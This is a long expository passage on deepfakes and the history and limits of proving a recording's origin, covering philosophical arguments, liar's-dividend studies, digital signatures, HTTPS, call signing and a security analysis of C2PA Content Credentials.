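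*Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical debate, cites Richard Moran's observation that a photograph can be good evidence even if the person who took it never meant it as a true record of anything. It may also show things the photographer failed to notice. Footage of a street fight from a known liar's doorbell camera could be strong evidence, even though his own account would not be. Recordings have always been reliable only if people don't tamper with them, but what an unaltered recording shows does not depend on what those people believe or want others to believe. Deepfakes threaten this advantage because they let a person make a recording show whatever he wants others to believe.

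An obvious objection is that Photoshop should already have caused the crisis. Rini gives several replies. Video grips people more than still pictures do. Machine learning allows fakers to produce videos in bulk, and to produce a second one quickly when somebody doubts the first. The remaining reply is that video had been propping up the still photograph all along. When a picture circulated in 2019 that seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist went looking for video to find out what had happened. (The video was only slightly less odd.)

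In 2020, faking a video of someone took skill and many images of that person. Today anyone can type a description and get a convincing clip, including one from another angle. In 2016, two videos of the same incident were strong evidence mainly because faking both by the next day seemed impossible. Two videos are still good evidence if they come from unconnected strangers, but viewers then have to know something about the people who filmed them.

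### Fallis on how much a video tells its viewer

The philosopher Don Fallis reaches a similar worry with simpler premises. He takes his account of information from Brian Skyrms, who studies signals. In Cavedon-Taylor's summary, a signal *R* carries the information that *S* is true if and only if

P(*R* given *S*) > P(*R* given not *S*),

and the more the first probability exceeds the second, the more information the signal carries. Fallis's next step is that a video of an event is such a signal, since one is much more likely to exist if the event took place. Deepfakes raise the second probability. Videos therefore carry less information than they used to, including the genuine ones.

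Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 rumours of bribery are going around and 100 of them are true. Half of the true rumours produce a genuine video, which gives 50 videos. When faking was hard, perhaps one of the 900 false rumours also produced a video, so a viewer could be about 98 percent sure that the bribe was real. If cheap software leads forgers to make videos for 50 of the false rumours, that figure falls to 50 percent. The genuine videos have not changed, but a video is now only 9 times as likely to appear for a true rumour as for a false one, down from 450 times.

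Fallis compares this to snakes. The venomous coral snake has bands that warn predators off, and the harmless king snake has similar ones. The more king snakes there are, the less reliably the bands indicate venom. In an interview for Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), he said that once fakes were cheap and easy to make, videos would be no better as evidence than drawings.

Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, points out that fakes may lead people to believe false things, stop believing true things, or give up on inquiry because checking takes too long. He argues that this can happen even when no fakes are present, as long as they probably exist in the places where people get their information.

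Fallis's probabilistic reasoning is hard to fault, and the history of photography doesn't undermine it, because it doesn't assume that photographs were ever free of manipulation. The size of the effect is more doubtful. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, also start from animal signals and accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives, but think the threat might still be negligible. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, challenges both Fallis and Rini and doubts that the technology is well suited to believable political lies, though this was easier to doubt when most deepfakes looked visibly fake.

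A single figure for all videos also hides differences between sources. In the bribery example, forgers faked videos for 50 of the 900 false rumours, but hardly any of those would appear in a newspaper that checks its footage and sacks people like Walski. Viewers who can tell which videos came from such a newspaper are nearly as well off as before, but those who see the same clips without the source can judge them only by the average for all videos. On Fallis's account, then, the damage depends heavily on whether viewers know where a recording came from, which is a fair argument for provenance.

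### Habgood-Coote's reply

Habgood-Coote thinks Rini has misdescribed what people were trusting. Drawing on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, he compares a camera to a thermometer. Somebody who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it to have done their jobs, even though she isn't taking any particular person's word. Similarly, somebody who believes a news photograph relies on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures, with its rules and penalties. He argues that deepfakes cannot take away the direct look at events that Rini describes, because recordings never offered it. In his view, deepfakes are another way of breaking rules that people have always broken to some extent.

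His second argument is historical. If the existence of deceptive fakes were enough to make video useless as evidence, then nineteenth-century fakes should have made photography useless too, and hardly anyone wants to say that nobody could learn anything from a newspaper picture in 1900. Newspapers dealt with faking by changing what photographers expected of one another, and he would like "deepfake" to become a term of shame in the same way. He also wants sites to ban the forums and remove the money behind deepfake pornography, which he thinks could be cheaper and more effective than building detectors.

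A photograph can mislead even if nobody has faked it. Until the 1980s, manufacturers and printers calibrated colour film for white skin, using reference cards that showed pale women, so dark faces often came out as shadows. A signed record of how such a photograph was made would have been accurate, although the photograph misrepresented the person in it.

The contrast between Soviet and American newsrooms supports him, as does the way newspapers got through the arrival of Photoshop. But some of his evidence is out of date. In 2023 he could point out that a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky had the head off-centre from the neck, and that good fakes needed skilled impersonators. Neither point helps his case now. A more lasting problem is that the rules he admires developed when faking was laborious. Appert needed a studio, actors and patience, and editors had only a few people with darkrooms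 to watch. Shame and dismissal probably deterred faking only because so few people could do it well.

If so, Rini is right that the technology matters, but Habgood-Coote is also right that it never made photographs trustworthy on its own. Credentials would have to revive a practice in which faking has consequences. They can help by showing who is responsible for a fake, but people still have to care enough to hold that person accountable.

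### The liar's dividend

People can also exploit doubts about recordings without faking anything, by calling a genuine one a deepfake. In 2019, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described the benefit to liars as the "liar's dividend". They expected more people to try this as the public learned that video and audio can be faked, and that knowledge does make the excuse more believable.

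The excuse that a recording may not be genuine is older than deepfakes. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment and released a recording. Fukuda said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public was unimpressed, and he had to resign. A few months later, opponents of Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, claimed that a video of him was a deepfake. He had not appeared in public since a stroke, and some thought he was dead. Rini reports that the video was probably genuine, since Bongo later reappeared, but that the accusation contributed to a failed coup.

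*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023) analyzed 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. It found that much of the misinformation consisted of people calling real media deepfakes, and that some users believed world leaders had died and been replaced by AI. Because the study selected tweets that mentioned deepfakes, its results cannot show how common such suspicion was among the general public.

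Schiff, Schiff and Bueno have run the most direct tests of whether politicians benefit from the liar's dividend. In five survey experiments, published in 2024 in the *American Political Science Review*, they showed more than 15,000 American adults text or video reports of real scandals involving politicians. Participants then read a hypothetical response from the politician and said how far they supported him or her. In some versions the politician falsely called the story misinformation, sometimes suggesting that nobody can know what is true these days and sometimes rallying supporters against hostile opponents. In others the politician apologised or stayed silent.

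Politicians gained support by falsely dismissing text reports as misinformation. Their support rose both within their own party and outside it, and by more than when they apologized or stayed silent. The tactic was largely ineffective against video. The false claims also did not reduce participants' general trust in the media, which is evidence against the idea that each such denial reduces trust.

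These results suggest that video still served as Rini's backstop at the time of the experiments, and that text had already lost that power, if it ever had it. But the experiments ended before anyone could generate a convincing video from a typed sentence. Video may have held up because participants thought it was hard to fake, in which case the result for text is the better guide to how video will fare now. Seeing and hearing a politician say something may also simply be more persuasive, whatever people know about AI. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

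Other experiments show how easily suspicion spreads to genuine material. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, viewers were warned that one of five videos was fake, but only 21.6 percent picked it out correctly. The rest accused at least one genuine video. In 2020, Vaccari and Chadwick found that a deepfake of Barack Obama, shown in different versions to 2,005 people in Britain, left more of them uncertain than deceived. The uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less. This finding is closer to Rini's fourth premise than the American results are, though both studies measured immediate reactions, not habits.

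Recent denials have come from people with large audiences. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that a photograph of the crowd at Kamala Harris's rally at Detroit's airport was an AI fake and that nobody had been there. Thousands of people had been there, and news agencies and people in the crowd had pictures from many angles. These independent witnesses were much more useful against Trump's claim than a signature from the Harris campaign would have been, because he was accusing the campaign itself of lying.

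In September 2025 a clip showed somebody throwing a bag from an upstairs window of the White House. Officials told reporters that it showed a contractor doing maintenance, but Trump, apparently unaware of this, later said it was probably AI. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. Little was at stake, but the episode shows that a president's first instinct when shown an awkward video was to call it artificial.

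### How much photographs ever settled

Photographs and films have been much better at getting people to agree that something happened than at getting them to agree about what it meant. Abraham Zapruder's home movie of President Kennedy's assassination is probably the most closely studied film in history. Witnesses in the plaza disagreed about where the shots came from, but almost everyone accepts that the film is real and shows the president being shot. American television first broadcast it nationally in 1975, and the next year Gallup found that 81 percent of Americans thought more than one person was involved in the killing.

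The video of Rodney King's beating is closer to the photograph that Nadia, Tom and Ruth saw. In 1991 a Los Angeles resident filmed police officers hitting King as he lay on the ground, and television stations showed the tape around the world. At the trial, the officers' lawyers played the tape frame by frame and argued that each blow was a response to King's movements, but they did not call it a fake. The jury acquitted the four officers on all but one charge, on which it could not agree. Riots broke out over the verdict even though both sides accepted that the officers had struck him.

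Even agreement that an event had happened was never complete, though it could be very broad. In 1999, when Gallup asked Americans about the moon landing, 6 percent thought the government had staged it and 89 percent did not. Credentials could restore roughly that much agreement at most, and it formed when a few broadcasters and newspapers chose the pictures and most people trusted them. According to Gallup, 72 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media in 1976, and only 28 percent did in 2025. Provenance can show people that a picture came from one of those organisations, but that is useful only if they trust the organisation.

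Pictures from outside the press have sometimes had more effect. Rini notes that phone videos of police brutality gave Black Americans a way to confront a public that had not believed them. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident during an arrest. Darnella Frazier, who was 17, had filmed an officer kneeling on his neck, and her video discredited that account within a day. The officer's trial followed both the old rule and the new one, because the jury saw recordings from several cameras and also heard Frazier describe in person what she had seen. Her video had no credential, but it convinced people because other recordings agreed with it and she was willing to publicly vouch for it.

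## Digital signatures, secure websites and verified phone calls, 1976 to 2025

Darnella Frazier could vouch for her video in court. People who deal with each other over a network usually have no such witness, so since the 1970s engineers have tried to provide proof of origin with cryptography. Electronic signatures, secure websites and verified phone calls have been used long and widely enough to show what happens to trust when such proof becomes available. The cryptography mostly worked as its designers intended, but the three systems differed in who had to pay for the proof, who checked it, and what people lost by doing without it.

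### Signing without ink

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University pointed out in *New Directions in Cryptography* that business relied on written signatures because anybody could recognise a signature, but only its owner was supposed to be able to make it. Electronic messages had no equivalent, since whoever received one could copy or alter it perfectly. Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each person a secret key for signing and a public key that everybody else could use to check the signature. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical way to do this the following year.

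By the 1990s some legislators expected citizens to carry cryptographic keys routinely. Utah passed the first law on digital signatures in 1995 and set up a system of licensed firms to issue certificates. The system was used very little, and Utah repealed the law in 2006.

Under the US ESIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot reject a contract merely because its signature is electronic. Almost any electronic sound, symbol or process counts as a signature if the person intends it as one. President Clinton signed the bill with a pen and then again with a smart card. Hardly anyone else used smart cards to sign, because the Act also let people sign by clicking a button.

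The European Union tried to encourage both simple and strong electronic signatures. Its 1999 directive recognised simple ones, such as a PIN or a name typed under an email. It also created a strong form, now called a qualified signature, which required a certificate from a supervised issuer and a secure device to hold the key, usually a smart card. In return, every member state had to treat a qualified signature like a handwritten one.

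The European Commission admitted in its *Report on the operation of Directive 1999/93/EC* (2006) that people had used qualified signatures much less than expected. They mostly used simpler electronic signatures, especially in online banking, where most banks gave customers one-time passwords. The Commission thought the main reason was economic. A bank that let customers use its signing device elsewhere could become liable for other people's transactions and would gain little in return. Smart cards and readers were also expensive, and certificates often worked with only one application. No one was sure how to keep a signed file readable and checkable for 30 years, as some laws required.

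The European directive also gave legal recognition to simpler signatures, so a company that accepted a typed name could still take the customer to court. This meant the directive put no pressure on anyone to adopt the more secure kind, whereas English courts had turned away people without charters.

The EU replaced the directive with the eIDAS regulation, adopted in 2014, whose rules on signatures took effect in 2016. The strong form has done better since then. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021) reports 202 active providers of qualified services, up from 150 in 2016, and 152 services that issued certificates for qualified signatures. These figures count suppliers, so they are weak evidence of how many people sign this way. Spain had 36 providers and Denmark had none. The European Commission's *Report on the evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2021)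 describes take-up as higher than before but uneven across countries and services. Estonia, which began putting signing keys on its national identity cards in 2002, shows that a whole population can use the strong form if the state hands it out and public offices accept it.

Elsewhere, most people who sign online do something much simpler. A tenant clicks a link in an email and types her name, which the software turns into imitation handwriting. The signing company records her email address and the time, and may put its own digital signature on the finished lease. Cryptography therefore protects the company's record, but the main evidence that the tenant was the person who clicked is that she had access to her email account. If she later denies signing, the landlord will point to the deposit she paid and the months she lived in the flat. Landlords can accept such weak signatures because they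 rarely depend on the signature alone.

### How the padlock became ordinary

Web browsers have shown a padlock on secure pages since the early versions of Netscape in the 1990s, according to the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). The padlock meant that the browser was using HTTPS, which encrypts traffic so that nobody along the way can read or change it, and that the site had presented a certificate for the name in the address bar. It was supposed to make people comfortable typing a card number into a web page, and banks and shops told their customers to look for it. Certificates cost money and took some technical work to install, so few other sites got one.

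The use of HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts its share of Chrome page loads at 30 to 45 percent in 2015 and 95 to 99 percent around 2020, with little change since. Google (2016) reported in November of that year that more than half of the pages people opened in Chrome on desktop computers were encrypted.

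Free certificates were one cause. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, issued its first trusted certificate in September 2015. Its software asks the site to prove that it controls its domain name, for example by publishing a particular file there, and then issues and renews the certificate without anybody filling in a form. ISRG (2025), the organisation that runs the service, says that it had issued a million certificates by March 2016 and a billion by 2020. In Firefox, by ISRG's account, the encrypted share of page loads rose from below 30 percent to about 80 percent worldwide in roughly five years and then stayed there, though it is close to 95 percent in the United States. (In its annual report, ISRG (2025) gives the starting share as 39 percent. Measures of web traffic differ, but they all show the same steep rise.)

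Browser makers pressed websites to adopt encryption. Google's search engine began to favour HTTPS sites slightly in 2014. In January 2017 Chrome began to show "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to every unencrypted page. A shop owner who had never thought about encryption now had customers asking about the warning on her site. She could fix the problem in an afternoon for free, and her customers did not need to know anything about certificates.

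### What people made of the mark

Companies could also pay for a stronger certificate, known as extended validation. The issuer spent days or weeks checking that a legally registered company ran the site, and browsers then showed the company's name beside the web address. Customers were supposed to notice if the name was missing from a fake copy of their bank's site.

Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether people would notice if the company name disappeared. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the name from 1 percent of its users, who saw an ordinary padlock instead, and kept showing it to another 1 percent. Each group contained millions of people. If customers relied on the name, those who could no longer see it should have left sooner or hesitated to enter their details. Users who could not see the name submitted forms on 43.49 percent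 of their visits, compared with 43.45 percent in the group that saw it. They accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved card number 55.9 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent.

People who could see the name opened the information box behind it on 0.25 percent of page loads, compared with 0.02 percent for those who could not, but few did anything once it was open. Of the 20 most visited sites with these certificates, only one had a statistically significant drop in visits after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment shows that people do not react to a missing name on a site that looks right in every other way. A missing name might still make someone suspicious of a clumsy imitation with a strange address.

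The researchers also showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC. For some, they changed the country code next to the company's name to make it look registered in Russia, Mexico or Brazil. At most 8 percent in any group mentioned the odd code, and one person who saw the Mexican code thought it "seems legit". The attack was realistic because company names are unique only within a jurisdiction. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll had registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as the well-known payments company, and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. Chrome moved company names out of the address bar later in 2019.

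The ordinary padlock was more familiar, but people misread it. In Google's 2021 research, only 11 percent of participants understood what it meant, according to Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites*. Many thought it meant the site itself was trustworthy. The security firm PhishLabs found the padlock on a quarter of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, in the third quarter of 2017 and on about half of them a year later. In June 2019 the FBI warned the public not to trust a site just because it had a lock. Google said that by 2023 nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS. In September of that year, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon that opens the site's settings.

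Free certificates helped phishers as much as honest site owners, because Let's Encrypt checks who controls a domain but not what they do with it. The padlock had been a rough sign of respectability when only banks and established shops had it, although nobody designed it as one. It lost that meaning once almost every site had it. On Fallis's account of information, a signal that appears almost as often on fraudulent sites as on honest ones carries almost no information about fraud.

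HTTPS delivered the protection it was designed for. Someone who checks her bank balance in a café today is much safer from eavesdroppers than she would have been in 2010, even if she has never looked at the address bar.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

Browsers accepted certificates from hundreds of issuers, and any issuer could vouch for any website, a weakness that visitors could not spot. In the summer of 2011, someone broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. An attacker who had that certificate and controlled the network between a user and Google could pose as Gmail, and most browsers would show a padlock.

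DigiNotar noticed the break-in during July and cancelled some certificates but did not tell the public. At the end of August, an Iranian Gmail user asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing him a warning. Chrome had a short built-in list of the issuers allowed to certify Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Users of other browsers had no such protection. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had received the false Google certificate, nearly all in Iran.

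The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trust lists within days. The removal also affected the Dutch government, which had been using DigiNotar's certificates for its own websites and had to take over the company's operations. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

Engineers at Google then designed a way to catch false certificates sooner, called Certificate Transparency. It works as follows:

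1. The issuer sends each new certificate to public logs that independent organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to publish the certificate, and the website presents these receipts to the browser along with the certificate itself.
3. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single short code represents the whole log. If somebody changes or deletes an old entry, the code no longer matches the copies that outsiders have kept.
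4. Site owners, or services that work for them, search the logs for certificates that they never asked for.

Chrome has required these receipts for all new certificates since April 2018. Anybody can search the logs, and nobody can insert or remove an entry without being noticed. An issuer can still make a false certificate, but the logs make it very hard to use one without leaving evidence, and a few companies can punish whoever is responsible. In 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created certificates for google.com without permission. Further investigation found more lapses, and by October 2018 Chrome had stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old system.

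Ordinary users played almost no part in this, and most have never heard of DigiNotar or Symantec. The web became more trustworthy because a handful of browser makers could ruin a certificate issuer that behaved badly. People trusted the system without knowing who ran it, which works only as long as those companies use their power well and enough people accept that they have it.

### Phone calls with a signature

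Internet calling made it cheap to dial millions of numbers automatically and easy to fake the number that appears on the recipient's screen. Americans came to dread robocalls, automated calls that often try to sell or steal something. In 2019 Congress ordered phone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN, and the largest had to have it running by mid-2021.

The system works between phone companies. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the American communications regulator, explains that the caller's company attaches a signed record to the call. The record contains the company's name, the caller's number and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows the customer may use that number, a B means it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number, and a C means it is passing on a call from elsewhere. The recipient's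 company checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as likely spam. The caller's company signs with its own certificate, so the signature does not come from the caller.

Five years after the deadline, many calls still arrive without a signature. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, collects data from hundreds of phone companies. According to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8 percent of calls arrived signed that month, the highest share the company has recorded, up from 44.5 percent in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026). Older lines that do not use internet technology drop signatures on the way. In 2025, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*, 85 percent of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed, but only 17.5 percent of traffic between smaller ones.

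TransNexus also reports what share of calls at each grade were robocalls. Combining these figures with each grade's share of calls gives a rough estimate of how many robocalls are signed, assuming both sets of figures describe the same calls.

| Grade in August 2026 | Share of all calls | Share of these calls that were robocalls | Estimated share of all robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | 17% |
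| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | 7% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | 20% |
| None reported | 52.5% | about 3.5% | 57% |

By this estimate, about 43 percent of robocalls have a grade, compared with 47.5 percent of all calls. (The grades add up to less than 54.8 percent, so the last row must include some signed calls.) A recipient who knows only that a call has been graded therefore learns almost nothing about whether it is a robocall. An A is more useful, since calls with that grade are half as likely to be robocalls as calls in general.

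Even an A depends on the honesty of the company that awards it, and some phone companies make their money from robocallers. At the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls, 71 percent of signed calls had an A. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, had signed them with an A and later paid a $1 million penalty. The signature correctly identified Lingo, which helped investigators, but it gave voters false assurance about who was calling.

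Regulators have noticed that people have little reason to rely on the system. FCC (2025) acknowledged that authentication often does not tell consumers who is calling, and proposed that phone companies also give the caller's name. In *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026), Trusty warned that companies' uneven use of the system undermines consumers' trust in verified calls. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises filings to the FCC, in which the most common complaints were about undeserved A grades and older lines that drop signatures. The rules that the FCC proposed in May 2026 would define the grades in law and make it easier to cut off companies that let illegal calls through.

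In July 2020, a year before the deadline for the largest companies, the Pew Research Center found that only 19 percent of American adults generally answered their mobile phones when an unknown number called. Most of the rest let it ring and checked for a voicemail. Because of its date, the survey cannot show whether signatures have changed anything. But YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received about 53 billion robocalls in 2024, slightly fewer than the 58 billion or so it estimated for 2019, so they have little reason to answer more readily.

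### When a missing mark becomes the warning

The history of the web suggests a general pattern. When few sites are authenticated, browsers mark the ones that are. Once nearly all are, users learn little from the mark, so browsers phase it out and warn about the exceptions instead. Slides that Thompson and colleagues presented with their 2019 study show Chrome moving from a padlock with the word "Secure" to a padlock alone, and then to a plan for no mark. One slide compares this to a car's dashboard, which has a light for a faulty engine but none for a working one.

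People are very bad at noticing that something is missing. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, a 2007 experiment, researchers removed the signs of HTTPS from a bank's login page, and not one participant withheld a password as a result. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2019) give the lesson as "users don't notice the absence of indicators". The absence of HTTPS became a warning only when browsers detected it and displayed a written message. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues therefore recommended warnings that interrupt people over marks that reassure them.

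Such warnings also have to be rare. Thompson, Acer and colleagues announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask permission before it first opened any public site without HTTPS. When they tried this on a small share of users, the typical person saw less than one warning a week. They exempted private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because the risk is lower when an attacker has to be on the same local network. Certificates for such addresses are also hard to get, so the exemption avoids warnings that would usually be false alarms. If Chrome had introduced the same warning in 2015, when more than half of pages lacked HTTPS, people would have learned to click through it.

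The browser's warning means only that somebody could intercept the connection, though people may think it also covers whether the site's owner is honest. Nearly all phishing sites now have certificates, so a person who waited for a warning before becoming suspicious would be easy to defraud.

Electronic signatures fit the pattern only loosely. Simple ones are now so common that nobody remarks on them. People would question an unsigned contract, but they did so long before computers, as the Statute of Frauds shows. In most transactions, people aren't suspicious when a strong signature is missing, because most honest people don't use one.

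Phone calls fit the pattern worst. Call signing has been backed by law for five years and covers more than half of all calls, yet an unsigned call is hardly more suspicious than a signed one. This may be partly a matter of time, since the pattern applies when authentication is nearly universal and phone companies are a long way from that. However, higher coverage would not be enough if companies could still give an A rating to anyone who paid them. Chrome could stop trusting Symantec's certificates, but no single phone company or manufacturer has that kind of control over the American telephone network.

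On phones, people instead treat a number's absence from their contacts as a warning. Google's Pixel phones have been able to ask unknown callers who they are and why they are calling before the phone rings since 2018, and iPhones since 2025. The test is whether the owner knows the caller, which is close to how Tom would judge a picture from his cousin. It protects people fairly well, but it also makes it harder for honest strangers to reach them. If a clinic calls with test results from a number the patient doesn't recognise, the call will probably go to voicemail, whether or not the clinic's phone company signed it.

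## How Content Credentials work and what they can prove

Content Credentials use the same kind of certificates as secure websites, but a photograph is much harder to protect than a web page. A browser needs to check a website's certificate only while somebody is reading the page. A news photograph may pass through a camera, an editing program, a newspaper's website and several social networks, and someone may want to check it twenty years later.

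### From a meeting in San Jose to version 2.3

In November 2019 Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with the *New York Times* and Twitter. About 50 organisations then met in San Jose to discuss provenance, as Parsons and Rosenthol recount in *Content Credentials & the C2PA* (2024). Meanwhile a Microsoft team under Eric Horvitz was building a prototype to let viewers check that a broadcaster's video had reached them unaltered. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies founded C2PA in February 2021 to combine these efforts, and C2PA published the first full version of its standard a year later.

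Version 2.3 extended credentials to live video and plain text documents in January 2026 (C2PA, 2026). The conformance programme, which C2PA opened in late 2025, probably matters more for reliability. Until then, companies had interpreted the standard themselves, and checking tools had relied on an interim trust list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Under the programme, a company that makes a camera, an editing program or a checking tool signs a legal agreement and submits evidence that its product follows the rules. C2PA then adds the product to a public list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* describes two security levels, the higher of which relies on protection built into the hardware. A signing certificate records which level the product reached.

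### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose the picture of the police officer that Nadia saw on the newspaper's website came from a camera that signs its photographs. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes a record called a manifest. According to C2PA (2025), a manifest has three parts: a set of assertions, which are statements about the picture; a claim, which ties those statements to the signer; and a digital signature over the whole record. One assertion must list actions, such as "created", and another must contain a hash of the file. If the camera is online, it can also get a signed timestamp from an outside service, which shows that the file and its manifest existed by a certain time.

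An editor at the newspaper then crops the picture. This changes its pixels, so the hash in the camera's manifest no longer matches. The editing program keeps that manifest unchanged and adds a second one, containing a hash of the cropped file and a record of the crop. The program also lists the original photograph as a "parent ingredient", checks the camera's manifest and records the result. When the newspaper publishes the picture, its system adds another manifest and signs it with the newspaper's certificate.

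Nadia clicks the icon, and the checking tool does the following:

1. It finds the newest manifest, hashes the file again and compares the result with the hash on record.
2. It tests the signature with the public key in the newspaper's certificate.
3. It traces that certificate back to the firm that issued it and looks for that firm on a trust list.
4. It uses the timestamp to confirm that the certificate was in force when the newspaper signed.
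5. It reads the older manifests and shows Nadia the history they contain.

If everything matches, Nadia knows that the newspaper signed this exact file. The rest of the history consists of statements by whoever signed each manifest, and it can have gaps. If the editor had used a program that ignores credentials, the newspaper could still have signed the finished picture, and Nadia would have had to trust the newspaper about what happened in between. C2PA accepts such gaps and says that a viewer can still rely on the latest signer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a valid history may leave out what people are arguing about.

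### What happens on upload

Most people see news pictures on social networks and in messaging apps, which compress each upload to save space. The compressed picture may look the same, but its data are different, so it fails the hash test as a forgery would. C2PA also states that the standard does not protect against somebody removing a manifest, as Tom's messaging app did.

Jia and colleagues propose a measure for such losses, which they call durability:

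D = P(the check works after the journey, given that it worked before).

If 1,000 pictures with readable watermarks go through an app and 900 still have readable watermarks afterwards, the watermark's durability on that route is 0.9. The manifest on Tom's copy has a durability of 0 because his app removes the manifest from every image. The same manifest may have a durability close to 1 on the newspaper's own website, so a credential's durability depends on where the picture has been.

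If the newspaper had added a watermark, Tom could still use it to look up a stored copy of the manifest. Young and colleagues treat the result as high-confidence only if the hash in that manifest matches the file, which is possible if the app removed the record and changed nothing else. If the app also compressed the picture, the hashes differ. The watermark then shows that the picture probably derives from one the newspaper signed, but somebody may have altered it since.

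Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, which are approximate hashes that match similar-looking pictures. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of them depended on an exact hash match. Tom could therefore use the watermark to find the newspaper's original and compare it with his copy by eye, but no software could certify the copy. The watermark may also be missing, since researchers have shown that skilled attackers can remove even strong ones with hardly any loss of quality.

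Social networks could repair the chain themselves by checking the manifest when somebody uploads a picture, compressing the picture, and then signing a new manifest that names the original as its parent. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this. The viewer would then have to trust the network as well as the newspaper.

### The security study of April 2026

All of this assumes that checking tools work correctly. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member is from the US National Security Agency. They examined the standard, several checking tools and the conformance programme. They also used formal methods, describing the exchange of messages mathematically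 and using software to search for ways an attacker could deceive the participants.

According to one analysis, the C2PA standard makes only two security claims. The analysis proposes three more goals as necessary for any such system and concludes that C2PA meets none of the five.

| Goal | Does C2PA claim it? | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity: tools detect tampering with the credential | Yes | Some approved tools accept signatures from certificates that their issuers have cancelled |
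| Weak file integrity: tools detect changes to the protected parts of a file | Yes | A forger with a compromised key can sign an altered file, and the same tools may accept it |
| Timestamp agreement: the signer and the checking tool agree on the time | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp without detection |
| Validator consistency: approved tools reach the same verdict | No | Tools sometimes contradict each other about the same file |
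| Strong file integrity: tools detect a change to any part of a file | No | Some parts lie outside the hash, and an attacker can change them freely |

Cancelled certificates are the most serious problem, because cancellation is the main remedy when somebody steals a key. C2PA made it optional to check for cancellation, partly for privacy, since a tool that asks an issuer about one certificate reveals something about what the user is looking at. The researchers seem right to reply that a tool could instead download the full list of cancelled certificates, which would reveal much less, but C2PA forbids this. C2PA does recommend storing proof inside the manifest that the certificate was good at the time of signing, but that does not help if the issuer learns of the theft only afterwards.

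The timestamp in a Content Credential covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp. Somebody can replace it, and checking tools will display the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp service certifies only the current time, so a replacement should make an old picture look newer, not older. That could still do harm, for example if somebody passed off old riot footage as today's.

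The unprotected parts of a file are meant to let people delete sensitive details, such as their location, without breaking the signature. But when the researchers changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, an approved tool displayed the false location without detecting the change. The researchers suggest handling such deletions with additional signatures.

C2PA and its critics also describe the conformance programme differently. C2PA says a certificate's security level reflects an analysis of the product's design and of its condition when the certificate was issued. The researchers say approval rests largely on what companies report about themselves, without examination of source code or of how the product works. They may disagree partly because they are looking at different products. C2PA's security requirements apply to the cameras and programs that create credentials,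 and the researchers complain that there are none for the tools that check them.

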